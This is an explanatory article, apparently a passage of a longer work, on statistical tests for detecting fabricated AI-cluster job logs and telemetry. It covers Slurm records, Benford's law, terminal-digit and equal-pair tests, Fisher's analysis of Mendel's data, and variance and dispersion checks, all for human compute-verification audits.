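# Statistical detection of fabricated compute and job logs

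## What cluster logs record and how a statistical check works

Statistical detection of fabricated logs means using only the numbers in records of computer work to judge whether that work took place. The records discussed here come from AI clusters, the large groups of linked chips on which companies train and run AI models. Suppose the company running a cluster (the operator) gives an outside inspector six months of job logs. The inspector cannot go back and observe those months and has no independent records to compare, so must judge whether the logs are forged from their columns of times, chip counts and sensor readings. Most of the available tests were developed for other material, such as accounts and research data. Nobody appears to have published a trial of them on forged logs from an AI cluster, so any claim about how they would perform there is an inference.

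The situation is hypothetical for now, but it follows from proposals to slow AI development by agreement. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the number of signatories as of 29 July and noted that the letter asks no company to slow down yet. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every such scheme would depend on audited records of how companies use their chips. Under the plan that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put forward, each company would enter every workload in a database, with its user, chip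 type, time window and chip-hours, and a third-party auditor would verify the published totals. An auditor in that position has to ask whether the entries are true. (Chips that the operator never declares are a separate problem, and no test on the log will find them.)

### The job log and the telemetry

A cluster's scheduler is the program that queues users' requests and assigns chips to them. The job log is the scheduler's table of jobs. Telemetry is the stream of regular sensor readings from the hardware. The table below shows one invented job record. Its field names come from Slurm, a widely used scheduler, and their meanings are based on documentation from SchedMD, Slurm's developer.

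| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 482913 | The scheduler's number for the job |
| User | u0147 | The account that ran it |
| Submit | 2026-03-11T14:02:37 | When the user submitted the job |
| Start | 2026-03-11T14:09:05 | When the job began |
| End | 2026-03-11T20:51:48 | When the job terminated |
| Elapsed | 06:42:43 | Running time in hours, minutes and seconds |
| AllocTRES | node=8,gres/gpu=64 | Resources assigned: 8 machines with 64 AI chips (GPUs) between them |
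| State | FAILED | Final status |
| ExitCode | 1:0 | The number that the job's script returned, then the signal that killed it, if any |

Several of these values depend on others. Elapsed must equal End minus Start, and 64 chips running for 6.71 hours come to 429.6 chip-hours, which count toward the total the operator declares. Jobs running at the same time cannot hold more chips than the cluster has. An inspector can check all of this with arithmetic, without statistics, but a careful forger will have made sure the log passes these checks.

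Logged times are less exact than they look. Feitelson, Tsafrir and Krakov (2014) describe a public collection of supercomputer and cluster logs in *Experience with using the Parallel Workloads Archive*, and they warn that logs rarely define "start" precisely. It may mean when the scheduler decided to run the job, when the first process began, when the last process began, or when the logging software was notified. Slurm also resets a job's submit time if the job goes back into the queue. Some fields can be edited after they are recorded, since a standard command changes a job's comment or its derived exit code (the highest exit code among the job's steps).

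An inspector may see even less than the table shows. The archive's standard format gives each job one line of numbers, with −1 for missing values and a numerical code in place of each user's name. In that format, the example contains only a submit time, a wait of 388 seconds, a run of 24,163 seconds, 64 processors and a few codes. Neither version gives the job's purpose. The type of chip may also be missing. On the cluster studied in the University of Chicago's *Value Delivered*, Slurm's accounting shows that a job used a GPU but not which model.

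Telemetry fills some of the gap. These invented readings come from one of the 64 chips, around the start of the job:

| Time | Utilization (%) | Power (W) | Temperature (°C) | Last XID error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:09:00 | 0 | 61.8 | 30 | 0 |
| 14:09:15 | 0 | 63.2 | 30 | 0 |
| 14:09:30 | 41 | 158.7 | 33 | 0 |
| 14:09:45 | 100 | 372.4 | 40 | 0 |
| 14:10:00 | 100 | 389.1 | 45 | 0 |

Utilization measures how busy the chip was over a sampling period, which varies by product according to Datadog, a monitoring company. An XID is one of NVIDIA's numbered error codes for its chips, and 0 here means no error. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists hundreds of further items, some of them cumulative. Certain counts of memory errors, for example, can only go up. Another counter holds the energy the chip has used since its driver software last loaded, in millijoules. A chip drawing 389 watts for 15 seconds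 adds about 5.8 million to it, so a forger who raises the power readings has to raise the counter to match.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes six months of genuine logs, from March to August 2023, from two clusters at Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory datacenter with 4,704 chips. The job logs cover about 1.09 million jobs. Half of the jobs that used GPUs lasted two minutes or less, and roughly 40% of jobs failed, so the failed status in the invented record is not unusual. Separate monitoring systems collected chip, power and network data every 15 seconds. At that rate, the invented job would produce about 103,000 readings of each quantity across its 64 chips, and the whole datacenter would produce about five billion in six months.

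### Three ways to fabricate a log

In a fabricated log, some or all records describe work that did not happen as stated. The tests that might detect the fabrication depend largely on how the operator made the log.

A forger may invent numbers by hand for only the jobs that used the most chip time, since a million rows are too many to type. In Kalos, the smaller of the two Acme clusters by number of jobs, pretraining (the long runs that first produce a model) accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of chip time. The Kalos log has about 20,000 GPU jobs, so about 640 rows accounted for that 94.0%. One person could write those in a few days. Any habits people have when they make up numbers would then appear in the rows that matter most.

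Altering genuine records takes less work than inventing them. The operator can delete rows, shift times, copy a quiet week over a busy one, or change a label. Feitelson and colleagues report a real but harmless case, in which administrators of a Swedish supercomputer sometimes faked the submit times of jobs to give them a higher priority. The job ID also encoded the submit time, and the administrators hadn't changed it there, so the alteration could be found without statistics by comparing the two values. Relabelling is harder to catch. In a database like the one that Dean and Larsen propose, an operator could mark a research job as customer service and leave every time, chip count and power reading unchanged. Because the numbers would all be genuine, they would pass a test of whether they look natural. The inspector would have to check whether they fit the label.

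Records may also come from a program. A short script can fill a million rows in seconds with running times from a random-number generator, which lack the digit preferences people show when they invent numbers. But the output has only the structure that the programmer thought to include. If the script draws every job independently, for example, the log won't show the usual pattern of users resubmitting jobs soon after they crash. More elaborate programs can imitate a genuine log closely, and an operator can mix methods, for instance by generating the small jobs and editing the large ones by hand.

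### The logic of a test

Every statistical check begins with a model of genuine data, which describes what the numbers should look like if nobody tampered with them. For example, a job's running time in whole seconds is either even or odd. Nothing about training an AI model favors even seconds, so a reasonable model gives each job a one-half chance of either, independently of the other jobs.

The inspector next needs a test statistic, a single number computed from the log that measures its distance from the model. Here it can be the gap between the number of even running times and the number expected. Among 1,000 jobs the model predicts 500 even ones, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × ½ × ½), or about 16. Say the log has 560. The p-value is the probability, if the model is true, of a gap at least as large as the one observed:

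p = P(|X − 500| ≥ 60), where X is the number of even running times under the model.

This comes to about 0.00017, or 1 in 6,000. Either something very unlikely happened or the model is wrong, and the inspector would reject the model.

A genuine log can fail the test if the inspector's model is incomplete. Slurm keeps time limits in whole minutes, so every limit is an even number of seconds. Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 jobs ran until the scheduler stopped them exactly at their limits. All 120 would have even running times, and if the other 880 split equally, they would add 440 more, for a total of 560. The inspector would then reject the model because it left out time limits, even though the log is genuine. The figure 0.00017 measures how surprising the data would be if the log were untampered and followed the model. It is not the probability that the log is genuine, because the calculation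 doesn't include how often operators forge logs or what a forged log would look like.

Small p-values are especially easy to get from cluster logs, for two reasons. First, the calculation treats jobs as independent, but users often submit hundreds of near-identical jobs at once, and these tend to deviate from the model together. Second, the logs are large. In a log of 1.09 million jobs, the p-value would be below one in a billion if 50.3% of running times were even instead of 50%, and a quirk of the cluster's software could easily cause a deviation that small. With that much data almost any simple model will fail, so the inspector learns more from the size of the deviation than from the p-value, and also from whether a reference log (one from the same or a similar cluster that there is good reason to believe genuine) deviates in the same way.

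### Measuring how good a test is

To find out how well a test works, a researcher needs logs already known to be genuine or fabricated. Suppose the test gives each log a suspicion score. Five genuine logs score 4, 9, 13, 18 and 31, and four fabricated ones score 15, 26, 34 and 40. The researcher flags any log that scores above 25.

The false-positive rate is the share of genuine logs that the test flags, here one of five, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated logs that it flags, here three of four, or 75%. Moving the cut-off to improve one rate worsens the other. At a cut-off of 32, the test flags no genuine logs but only two of the four fabricated ones.

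AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. It does not depend on the choice of cut-off, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated log scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. The four fabricated and five genuine logs form 20 pairs. The fabricated log that scored 15 ranks above three of the genuine ones, the one that scored 26 ranks above four, and the other two rank above all five, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect test gives 1.

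The threshold chosen for the p-value sets the false-positive rate in advance, but only if genuine logs follow the model. In that case, an inspector who flags every log with p below 0.01 should wrongly flag 1% of genuine logs. In the example of even and odd seconds, genuine logs don't follow the model. Every genuine log with enough jobs that run into their time limits would fail, and the true false-positive rate could approach 100%. Running many tests on one log also raises the false-positive rate. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, will produce at least one false alarm in 64% of genuine logs.

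So the false-alarm rate has to come from genuine logs, which are scarce. One false alarm among five logs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 70%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 independent genuine logs with no false alarms. The main table of the Parallel Workloads Archive lists 22 logs, recorded between 1993 and 2012 on machines that mostly did other kinds of work. Splitting each log into weeks gives more samples, but weeks from the same cluster resemble one another, so they don't count as separate evidence about the next cluster.

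### The two conditions

These tests can expose a forgery only if genuine data has a known pattern and the forger fails to reproduce it. The test on even seconds did not meet the first condition, because the inspector assumed the wrong pattern. An inspector who knows about time limits can use them as a test, since genuine running times should pile up at round limits such as one hour or 24 hours, and a forger who had not thought of this would leave out those peaks.

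The second condition depends on who the forger is and what they know. A person inventing numbers may fail it without noticing. An operator who edits a few genuine rows keeps most of the log's patterns without effort. A programmer can reproduce any pattern they have heard of. The Acme logs are free to download, so inspectors can use them as a reference log, but operators can also use them as a template.

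## Tests on first and last digits

In many collections of numbers, more values begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the frequencies. The leading digit is d with probability

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d).

| Leading digit | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% |
| 2 | 17.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 9.7% |
| 5 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 6.7% |
| 7 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 5.1% |
| 9 | 4.6% |

A number's leading digit is its first nonzero digit, so 24,163 and 0.0024 both have a leading digit of 2. Auditors compare the leading digits in accounts and tax returns with the frequencies expected in genuine figures, because someone who invents figures may not reproduce those frequencies.

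The astronomer Simon Newcomb described the pattern in 1881. Li, Cong and Wang write in *Discussion on Benford's Law and Its Application* that he had noticed the library's books of logarithms were dirtiest at the front, where readers looked up numbers beginning with 1. The physicist Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern and in 1938 published a test of it on 20,229 numbers. He had taken them from newspapers, almanacs and scientific handbooks, according to his grandson's *Fourier Analysis and Benford Random Variables* (2020).

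Neither man defined which numbers the law should cover. In 1995 the mathematician Theodore Hill proved a theorem that gives one answer. If someone picks probability distributions at random, in a way that favors no particular scale, and pools samples from each, the leading digits of the pool converge to Benford's frequencies. Berger and Hill (2019), in *The Mathematics of Benford's Law*, suggest that this may be why Benford's mixed collection fitted so well. A job log also pools the work of many users, but they all share one cluster and its limits, so the log may not meet the theorem's condition.

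### Why leading digits are uneven

Any positive number is a power of ten multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10. The invented job in the previous section ran for 24,163 seconds, or 10⁴ × 2.4163. The base-10 logarithm of 24,163 is 4.383, and the fractional part, 0.383, depends only on the factor 2.4163. The leading digit is 2 whenever the fractional part lies between log10(2) = 0.301 and log10(3) = 0.477.

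The nine possible first digits divide the interval from 0 to 1 into nine unequal pieces. The piece for digit d has length log10(d + 1) − log10(d), which equals log10(1 + 1/d). If the fractional parts of the logarithms are uniform (spread evenly from 0 to 1), each digit occurs with a frequency equal to the length of its piece, as Benford's law states.

Multiplication is one process that makes the fractional parts of logarithms more uniform. A training job's running time is roughly the number of training steps times the seconds per step, and both depend on other factors, such as model size. The logarithm of the running time is therefore roughly a sum of the factors' logarithms. With more independent factors, this sum spreads over a wider range and its fractional part approaches a uniform distribution. Berger and Hill report such a theorem for repeated draws from any continuous distribution.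 They also warn that no simple argument explains every kind of data in which the law appears.

An inspector with a specific model of genuine data can calculate the digit frequencies directly. Let F(x) be the share of values below x. Numbers with leading digit d lie between d and d + 1, between 10d and 10(d + 1), and so on in both directions, so

P(d) = Σₖ [F((d + 1)·10ᵏ) − F(d·10ᵏ)], where k runs over all whole numbers, negative ones included.

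### Two worked examples

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its spread can be measured in decades, where one decade is a factor of ten. The physicist's grandson, Frank Benford (2017), in *Base Dependence of Benford Random Variables*, derives the density of the fractional part u for this case:

g(u) ≈ 1 + 2e^(−2π²σ²) · cos(2π(u − μ)).

Here μ is the mean of log10(x) and σ is its standard deviation in decades. Benford's law requires g(u) = 1 everywhere, so the ripple's size, 2e^(−2π²σ²), measures the departure from Benford's law.

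With σ = 0.5, about 95% of jobs have durations within a factor of ten of the median. The ripple is 2 × 0.00719, or about 1.4%, and the share of leading 1s stays between 29.7% and 30.5% whatever the median is. With σ = 0.3, about 95% of jobs fall within a factor of four of the median. The ripple rises to 34%, and the share of leading 1s ranges from 21% to 39% depending on the median.

With σ = 0.3 and a median of one hour, 16.6% of jobs last from 1,000 to 1,999 seconds and 6.3% from 10,000 to 19,999, so 22.9% of durations logged in seconds start with 1. If the log gives the same durations in hours, 35.2% start with 1, mostly because many jobs last between one and two hours. The share changes with the unit even though nobody has altered a record. Berger and Hill prove that only data obeying Benford's law keep the same digit frequencies in every unit.

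The second example is the exponential distribution, the standard model for the wait between events that occur independently at a constant rate. For a mean of m, F(x) = 1 − e^(−x/m). With a mean of one unit, the formula gives

P(1) = (e⁻¹ − e⁻²) + (e⁻⁰·¹ − e⁻⁰·²) + (e⁻⁰·⁰¹ − e⁻⁰·⁰²) + …
= 23.3% + 8.6% + 1.0% + … ≈ 33.0%.

Miller and Nigrini show in *Order Statistics and Benford's Law* that an exponentially distributed quantity never follows Benford's law exactly. From their formula, the share of leading 1s ranges from about 27% to 33%, depending on the mean. For exponential durations with a mean of one hour, the share is 27.2% when they are measured in seconds and 33.0% when they are measured in hours.

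Miller and Nigrini also use the exponential distribution to build a test that depends less on the original distribution. The inspector sorts the values and examines the digits of the gaps between neighbors. For independent draws from almost any smooth distribution, the gaps within a small part of the range are approximately exponential, so their digits nearly follow Benford's law. The test is poorly suited to a large job log, because among a million durations recorded in whole seconds, many neighbors are equal and the gap between them is zero.

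### Measuring the departure

The usual test of fit is the chi-square statistic. If n is the number of records, p_d the observed share with leading digit d and b_d Benford's frequency, then

χ² = n · Σ (p_d − b_d)² / b_d, summed over the nine digits.

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, and dividing by b_d gives more weight to a gap in a rare digit. If the records are independent and follow Benford's law, χ² exceeds 15.51 in 5% of samples and 20.09 in 1%.

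The factor n makes the test stricter as the log grows. For exponential durations recorded in seconds, with a mean of one hour, the sum is about 0.0061 when computed from the true digit frequencies. Chance variation adds about 8 to the statistic whatever the sample size. A genuine log of 1,000 such jobs would have a typical χ² of 8 + 6 = 14 and would pass more often than not. With 10,000 jobs, the typical value is 8 + 61 = 69, and the log would almost certainly fail.

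Li and colleagues found the same effect in share prices from Singapore's stock exchange. For 548 prices from one day, χ² was 2.23, an excellent fit. It rose to 45.5 for 11,015 prices from 20 trading days and 79.3 for 17,214 prices from 32 days, although the digit frequencies were about as close to Benford's as before. They attribute the rejections to sample size, but most of the added prices must have been the same shares on other days, at nearly the same price. Counting each price 20 times multiplies χ² by about 20 without adding much evidence, which would raise 2.23 to 44.6, close to the reported 45.5. Hundreds of near-identical jobs from one user would inflate the statistic in the same way.

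Mark Nigrini, an accounting researcher, recommends the mean absolute deviation (MAD) instead. It is the average gap between observed and expected frequencies:

MAD = (1/9) · Σ |p_d − b_d|.

On his scale, a MAD above 0.015 for first digits means nonconformity. In a large sample, the exponential durations above have a MAD of about 0.008, so they would pass. Nigrini based the cut-offs on his experience with many datasets, and Cerqueti and Lupi (2022), in *Severe Testing of Benford's Law*, object that the cut-offs have no firm statistical basis. They also show that MAD does depend on sample size, because chance gaps shrink in proportion to 1/√n. By their formula, 250 numbers drawn exactly from Benford's law have an expected MAD of 0.0149, so many such samples would fail. Chance alone would produce a MAD of about 0.009 for the roughly 640 pretraining jobs that used most of the chip time in Kalos,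 the Acme cluster described earlier.

Cerqueti and Lupi compared both measures on six large datasets that another researcher had called excellent examples of the law:

| Data | Records | χ², first digit | MAD, first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds between earthquakes, 2012 | 19,451 | 53.0 | 0.0048 |
| Populations of US towns and cities | 19,509 | 17.5 | 0.0031 |
| A company's price list | 15,194 | 57.7 | 0.0052 |
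| Distances to stars | 48,111 | 538.1 | 0.0109 |
| A genetic measurement | 91,223 | 34.7 | 0.0019 |
| Oklahoma state expenses | 967,152 | 955.7 | 0.0025 |

Every row fails the chi-square test at the 5% level and passes Nigrini's. To decide between them, Cerqueti and Lupi use a measure called severity. An analyst first chooses the smallest departure that would matter in practice. Severity is the probability of a less extreme result than the one observed if the true departure were only that large, so a high value is evidence that the true departure is larger. In their illustration, samples of 100 and 1,000 give the same p-value of 0.023, but the severity is 0.84 for the small sample and 0.12 for the large one. The small sample's result is therefore evidence of a departure that matters, but the large sample's result probably reflects a trivial one.

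By that standard, only the Oklahoma expenses departed substantially from Benford's law, and only when Cerqueti and Lupi tested the first two digits together. Amounts beginning 10, 15, 20 or 25 were more common than the law predicts, probably because of rounding, which also occurs in honest records. On Nigrini's scale, the same two-digit data are "marginally acceptable", a rating Cerqueti and Lupi call totally misleading.

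### Numbers that should not follow the law

Berger and Hill show that covering several powers of ten is neither necessary nor sufficient for data to follow Benford's law, although textbooks often advise using the law on data with such a range. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, 10ᵁ follows the law exactly but stays between 1 and 10. A uniform distribution never comes close to the law, however wide it is. For example, durations drawn uniformly between zero and 24 hours and written in seconds would lead with 1 only 12.9% of the time. A careless programmer could forge a log this way, and the first-digit test would detect it.

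Several features of genuine records also rule the law out:

- **Caps.** Jobs that a scheduler stops at a 24-hour limit all last 86,400 seconds, so they all lead with 8.
- **Minimum values.** If an operator leaves out jobs shorter than five minutes, the log has no durations between 100 and 299 seconds, which would have led with 1 or 2.
- **Narrow ranges.** A busy chip that draws between 350 and 399 watts always gives a reading that leads with 3.
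- **Assigned numbers.** Job IDs count upward, so those from 400,000 to 499,999 all lead with 4.

If a cluster's users always requested chips in powers of two, its chip counts would fail a Benford's law test even if the logs were genuine. The infinite sequence of powers of two obeys the law, but none of the powers up to 4,096 begins with 7 or 9.

A job's chip-hours, its chip count times its duration, may follow Benford's law more closely than either column alone. If chip count and duration are independent, the variances of their base-10 logarithms add. A duration with σ = 0.3 decades and a roughly lognormal chip count with σ = 0.4 give a product with σ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the ripple falls from 34% for duration alone to 1.4% for chip-hours. The variances don't simply add if large jobs tend to run longer or shorter than small ones, which the inspector would need a reference log to check.

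### Last digits and equal pairs

Under Benford's law, later digits are more evenly distributed. The second digit is 0 about 12.0% of the time and 9 about 8.5%, and by the fourth digit each value appears almost exactly 10% of the time. The terminal digit, the last one recorded, is usually uniform even in data that don't follow Benford's law, because neighboring values are about equally likely. For example, a job of nearly seven hours is no more likely to take 24,163 seconds than 24,164.

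The earlier argument works here with x/10 in place of log10(x), because the fractional part of x/10 gives the last digit of a whole number. If readings are normal with a standard deviation of s units in the last place, the ripple is 2e^(−2π²(s/10)²). If a chip's power varies with a standard deviation of 2 watts and the log records it to one decimal place, s is 20 and the last digits are practically uniform. If its temperature varies with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the log records whole degrees, s is 2 and the ripple is about 90%. The last digit then still carries information about the temperature, so the test does not apply. It also does not apply to memory-fault counts that are mostly 0 or 1.

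James Mosimann and colleagues developed tests of terminal digits for scientific data in papers from 1995 and 2002. *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, by Pitt and Helene Hill (2013), describes how the 2002 paper identified fabricated counts from final digits that had no bearing on the result. The test uses chi-square to compare the frequency of each of the ten digits with an expected 10%. With ten categories, the 5% critical value is 16.92.

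A related test counts the records whose last two digits are equal, such as 24,155. If both digits are uniform and independent, the expected share is 10%, because 10 of the 100 equally likely pairs are equal. In 2,000 records the expected number is 200, with a standard deviation of √(2000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or 13.4, so a count of 150 would be 3.7 standard deviations below the expected number. The test can expose a forger who uses all ten digits equally often but avoids repeating one. An excess of equal pairs is suspicious too. Pitt and Hill found unusually many in the data of one laboratory worker and no such excess among nine colleagues who used similar methods.

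Both tests are unreliable when the recording process restricts the final digits. Sensor readings taken every 15 seconds from the start of a minute have timestamps ending in 0 or 5. A power sensor with steps of 0.25 watts gives readings whose second decimal is always 0 or 5. Durations recorded in whole minutes and later converted to seconds all end in 0.

The problem is easier to miss when it affects only some of the jobs. In the earlier example of 1,000 jobs, 120 ran until they reached a limit set in whole minutes. Those 120 durations all end in 0, and if the other 880 have uniform final digits, another 88 do too. The log then has 208 final zeros instead of the expected 100, and χ² is about 130. Clock times can also cause false alarms. In a time such as 06:42:43, the seconds run from 00 to 59, so the second-to-last digit is never above 5. The last two digits are still equal in 10% of cases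 (six of the 60 possible values), but a test for uniform digits in both positions would reject genuine logs.

Pitt and Hill therefore ask for evidence that the terminal digits of a given kind of data are uniform. This evidence may come from a probability model, a simulation or genuine data collected in the same way. For a job log, the genuine data would be a reference log from the same scheduler with the same rounding. The R package *digitTests*, available on CRAN, tests first, last or last-two digits against Benford's law, the uniform distribution or any frequencies the user supplies. An inspector could supply the digit frequencies of the reference log.

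### The digits that people invent

A person's invented numbers might differ from genuine ones for two reasons. The first is a wrong idea of what random data look like. Someone who thinks all leading digits are equally likely would use each about 11% of the time. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) uses the uniform distribution as one model of human fabrication, because researchers often expect invented numbers to lean toward simple distributions. This kind of forgery would be easy to detect, since the typical χ² for first digits would be about 51 with only 100 records.

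A second factor is habit. A person inventing a duration probably starts with a plausible size, such as "about six hours", which settles the first digit but not the final ones. In choosing the final digits, the forger may avoid 0 and 5 because they look rounded, favor a few digits, or hesitate to write the same digit twice. These habits would not show in the first digit, but the terminal-digit and equal-pair tests might detect them. Experiments are needed to measure how often people do any of this.

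In 2007, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann suggested that the second digit may in some cases give a clearer sign of manipulation than the first. *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) reports his finding that people who fabricated data also favored small first digits, so their numbers resembled Benford's law without any special effort. *Benford's Law from 1881 to 2006* (Hürlimann, 2006) lists an earlier version of his paper, titled "Not the first digit!"

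A test of the second digit needs more data than a test of the first, because Benford's frequencies are much flatter there. If a forger chose digits uniformly, an inspector would need about 34 times as many records to detect the forgery from the second digit. With the 640 pretraining jobs in Kalos, the typical χ² would be about 17, which is very close to the 5% critical value, so the test would miss the forgery about half the time. A forger with stronger digit preferences would be easier to catch. Caps on the recorded values also affect the second digit. *Benford or not Benford* (2018) models data with an upper bound and finds that the frequencies of later digits shift with the bound. In its example with a maximum of 212, the second digit is 9 in 7.6% of cases, compared with 8.5% under Benford's law.

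Diekmann's argument applies to people who invent numbers without a digit test in mind. Berger and Hill point out that a programmer who knows Benford's law can satisfy it by raising 10 to a uniform random power. A random-number generator also produces uniform last digits by default. *Robust inference under Benford's law* develops tests for manipulators who know the law. The tests combine statistics that respond to different departures from it, and in simulations they had nearly as much power as the best single statistic for each kind of manipulation tried. They cannot detect a program that draws every number from Benford's law itself, because the digits then follow the law.

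## Tests for data that are too regular

Fabricated data can have realistic digits and still be too regular. Genuine measurements scatter around their average and occasionally fall far from it. Someone inventing data tends to start from the value they think is right and add only small deviations for realism because, as Fisher (1936) wrote in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, most people "underestimate the frequency of large deviations arising by chance".

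The chi-square statistic can detect this, but the inspector has to read it backwards. A large value normally counts against the model, but data that are too regular give a small one. If the model is true, the statistic averages k and has a standard deviation of √(2k), where k is its degrees of freedom, the number of gaps that can vary independently. (The nine leading digits have eight, because their shares must add up to 100%.) The p-value for excessive regularity is

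p = P(χ²ₖ ≤ observed value).

An inspector who looked only for large values would give this kind of forgery top marks.

### Fisher and Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel worked out the laws of inheritance by crossing pea plants and published his counts in 1866. His theory predicts, for example, that some crosses will give three round seeds for every wrinkled one. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, against predictions of 5,493 and 1,831. The chi-square is 19²/5493 + 19²/1831, or 0.26, with one degree of freedom. Chance alone gives a fit at least this close 39% of the time, so the result is unremarkable.

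Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, did the same for all of Mendel's experiments and added up the results:

| Experiments | Degrees of freedom | χ² | Chance of a closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits at once | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Makeup of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits at once | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Individual plants given as illustrations | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
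| Total | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

Most rows would pass on their own, but the total is about half of what is expected by chance. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and found a probability of about 2 in 100,000, even smaller than Fisher's.

Fisher also noticed that some of Mendel's data matched a slightly wrong prediction. Among plants showing a dominant trait, one third should breed true and two thirds should be hybrids. To tell them apart, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and counted it as a hybrid if any of them lacked the trait. A hybrid has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten offspring that all show the trait, in which case Mendel would have counted it as true-breeding. He should therefore have counted about 222 of 600 plants as true-breeding. He reported 201, almost exactly the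 200 he expected without correcting for this error. Fisher put the chance of a deviation this favorable at 1 in 29, and of a similar one in the three-trait experiment at 1 in 444.

An inspector could look for the same mistake in telemetry. If a cluster's power sensors are known to read 3% low, readings that average exactly what the chip's specification predicts are suspicious.

Fisher concluded that somebody had falsified most of Mendel's data, and suggested it was an assistant who knew what Mendel expected. He also considered a more innocent explanation, that whoever sorted the seeds decided doubtful cases, such as deformed or discolored seeds, in favor of the theory. He thought this couldn't explain the experiments that classified whole plants.

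Later writers have looked for other explanations of Mendel's close fits. Pires and Branco suppose that he repeated an experiment whenever its p-value fell below some level α, and published only the better result. With α at about 0.2, fits as close as Mendel's occur in roughly a third of simulations. The evidence that he did this is indirect. Mendel mentions further experiments without giving their numbers, but in the one case where he says he repeated an experiment because of a poor fit, he published both results.

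Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, deny that the close fit of Mendel's data needs explaining. They start from an analysis by the statistician A. W. F. Edwards, who divided the data into 84 ratios, allowed for the misclassified hybrids, and got a total chi-square of 48.9. Ellis and colleagues add four plants that Mendel had described separately, which raises the total for 88 ratios to between 86 and 91, about what chance predicts. But Mendel had picked those four as the extremes among roughly 500 plants, and by the usual formula they contribute about 41, nearly the whole increase. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the four are not a random selection, but reply that the ten plants Mendel listed from each experiment weren't either. They also argue that two of the experiments may have used the same plants, so Fisher should not have treated them as independent.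 Shared plants would make the total vary more but would leave its expected value at 84.

Pea geneticists still disagree about Mendel's data. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), in *Mendel*, report that Norman Weeden collected other researchers' pea data and found no general tendency toward unusually close fits. As explanations for Mendel's close fits, he favored biased scoring of ambiguous plants or falsification by an assistant, and could not rule out either. The test gives good reason to doubt that Mendel's published figures are a complete and unbiased set of counts, but it can't distinguish invented data from selected data. An operator who reruns a benchmark until the result looks normal, and logs only the last run, could produce the same pattern without inventing any numbers.

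### Standard deviations that agree too well

Fisher could calculate the expected counts from Mendel's theory. An inspector often has no such prediction for a cluster but can still check how much the spread varies between groups. The standard deviations of genuine samples from the same source will differ somewhat by chance. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, used reported means and standard deviations to identify two cases of fraud.

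Suppose an operator's summary covers five chips doing the same work. It gives the standard deviation of each chip's power, based on 25 readings taken hours apart: 8.1, 8.0, 8.2, 8.1 and 7.9 watts. The test has five steps:

1. Square the standard deviations to get the variances: 65.6, 64.0, 67.2, 65.6 and 62.4.
2. Standardize each variance by dividing it by the pooled variance, Σ(nⱼ − 1)sⱼ² / Σ(nⱼ − 1), where nⱼ is the number of readings from chip j and sⱼ its standard deviation. The pooled variance here is 65.0, and the standardized values are 1.01, 0.99, 1.03, 1.01 and 0.96.
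3. Measure how far apart they are. Their standard deviation is 0.028.
4. Simulate what sampling would produce. For each chip, draw a random value from the chi-square distribution with 24 degrees of freedom and divide it by 24. Standardize the five results as in step 2, record their standard deviation, and repeat many thousands of times.
5. Find the share of simulations with a spread of 0.028 or less.

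In simulations of five genuine chips, the spread is typically about 0.27, roughly ten times the reported 0.028. Only about 2 simulations in 10,000 give a spread that low.

The simulation assumes that all the groups share one population variance. If some chips were training a model and others were nearly idle, their true variances would differ, and the reported variances would be spread out even if a forger had made each group's data too regular. The test would tend to miss the forgery, so the inspector should compare only chips doing similar work.

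The test can also cause false alarms because the chi-square distribution in step 4 assumes that readings follow a normal distribution. The sample variance of 25 normal readings has a standard deviation of about 29% of the true variance, compared with 19% for 25 readings drawn uniformly between two limits. Utilization can't go above 100%, so the variances of genuine utilization readings may also agree more closely than the simulated variances do.

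### Counts that are too even

For counts, such as the number of jobs users submit each day, there is a simpler test. If jobs arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the daily counts equals their mean. The index of dispersion is the ratio of the two:

D = s² / x̄,

where x̄ is the mean of the counts and s² their variance. Over n days, (n − 1)D approximately follows the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

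Suppose a log covers 28 days, with a mean of 100 jobs a day and a variance of 25. Then D = 0.25, and the statistic is 27 × 0.25 = 6.75 on 27 degrees of freedom. If the daily counts were Poisson, the chance of a value that low would be about 1 in 38,000. A Poisson process with this mean has a standard deviation of 10 jobs a day, while the log's is 5.

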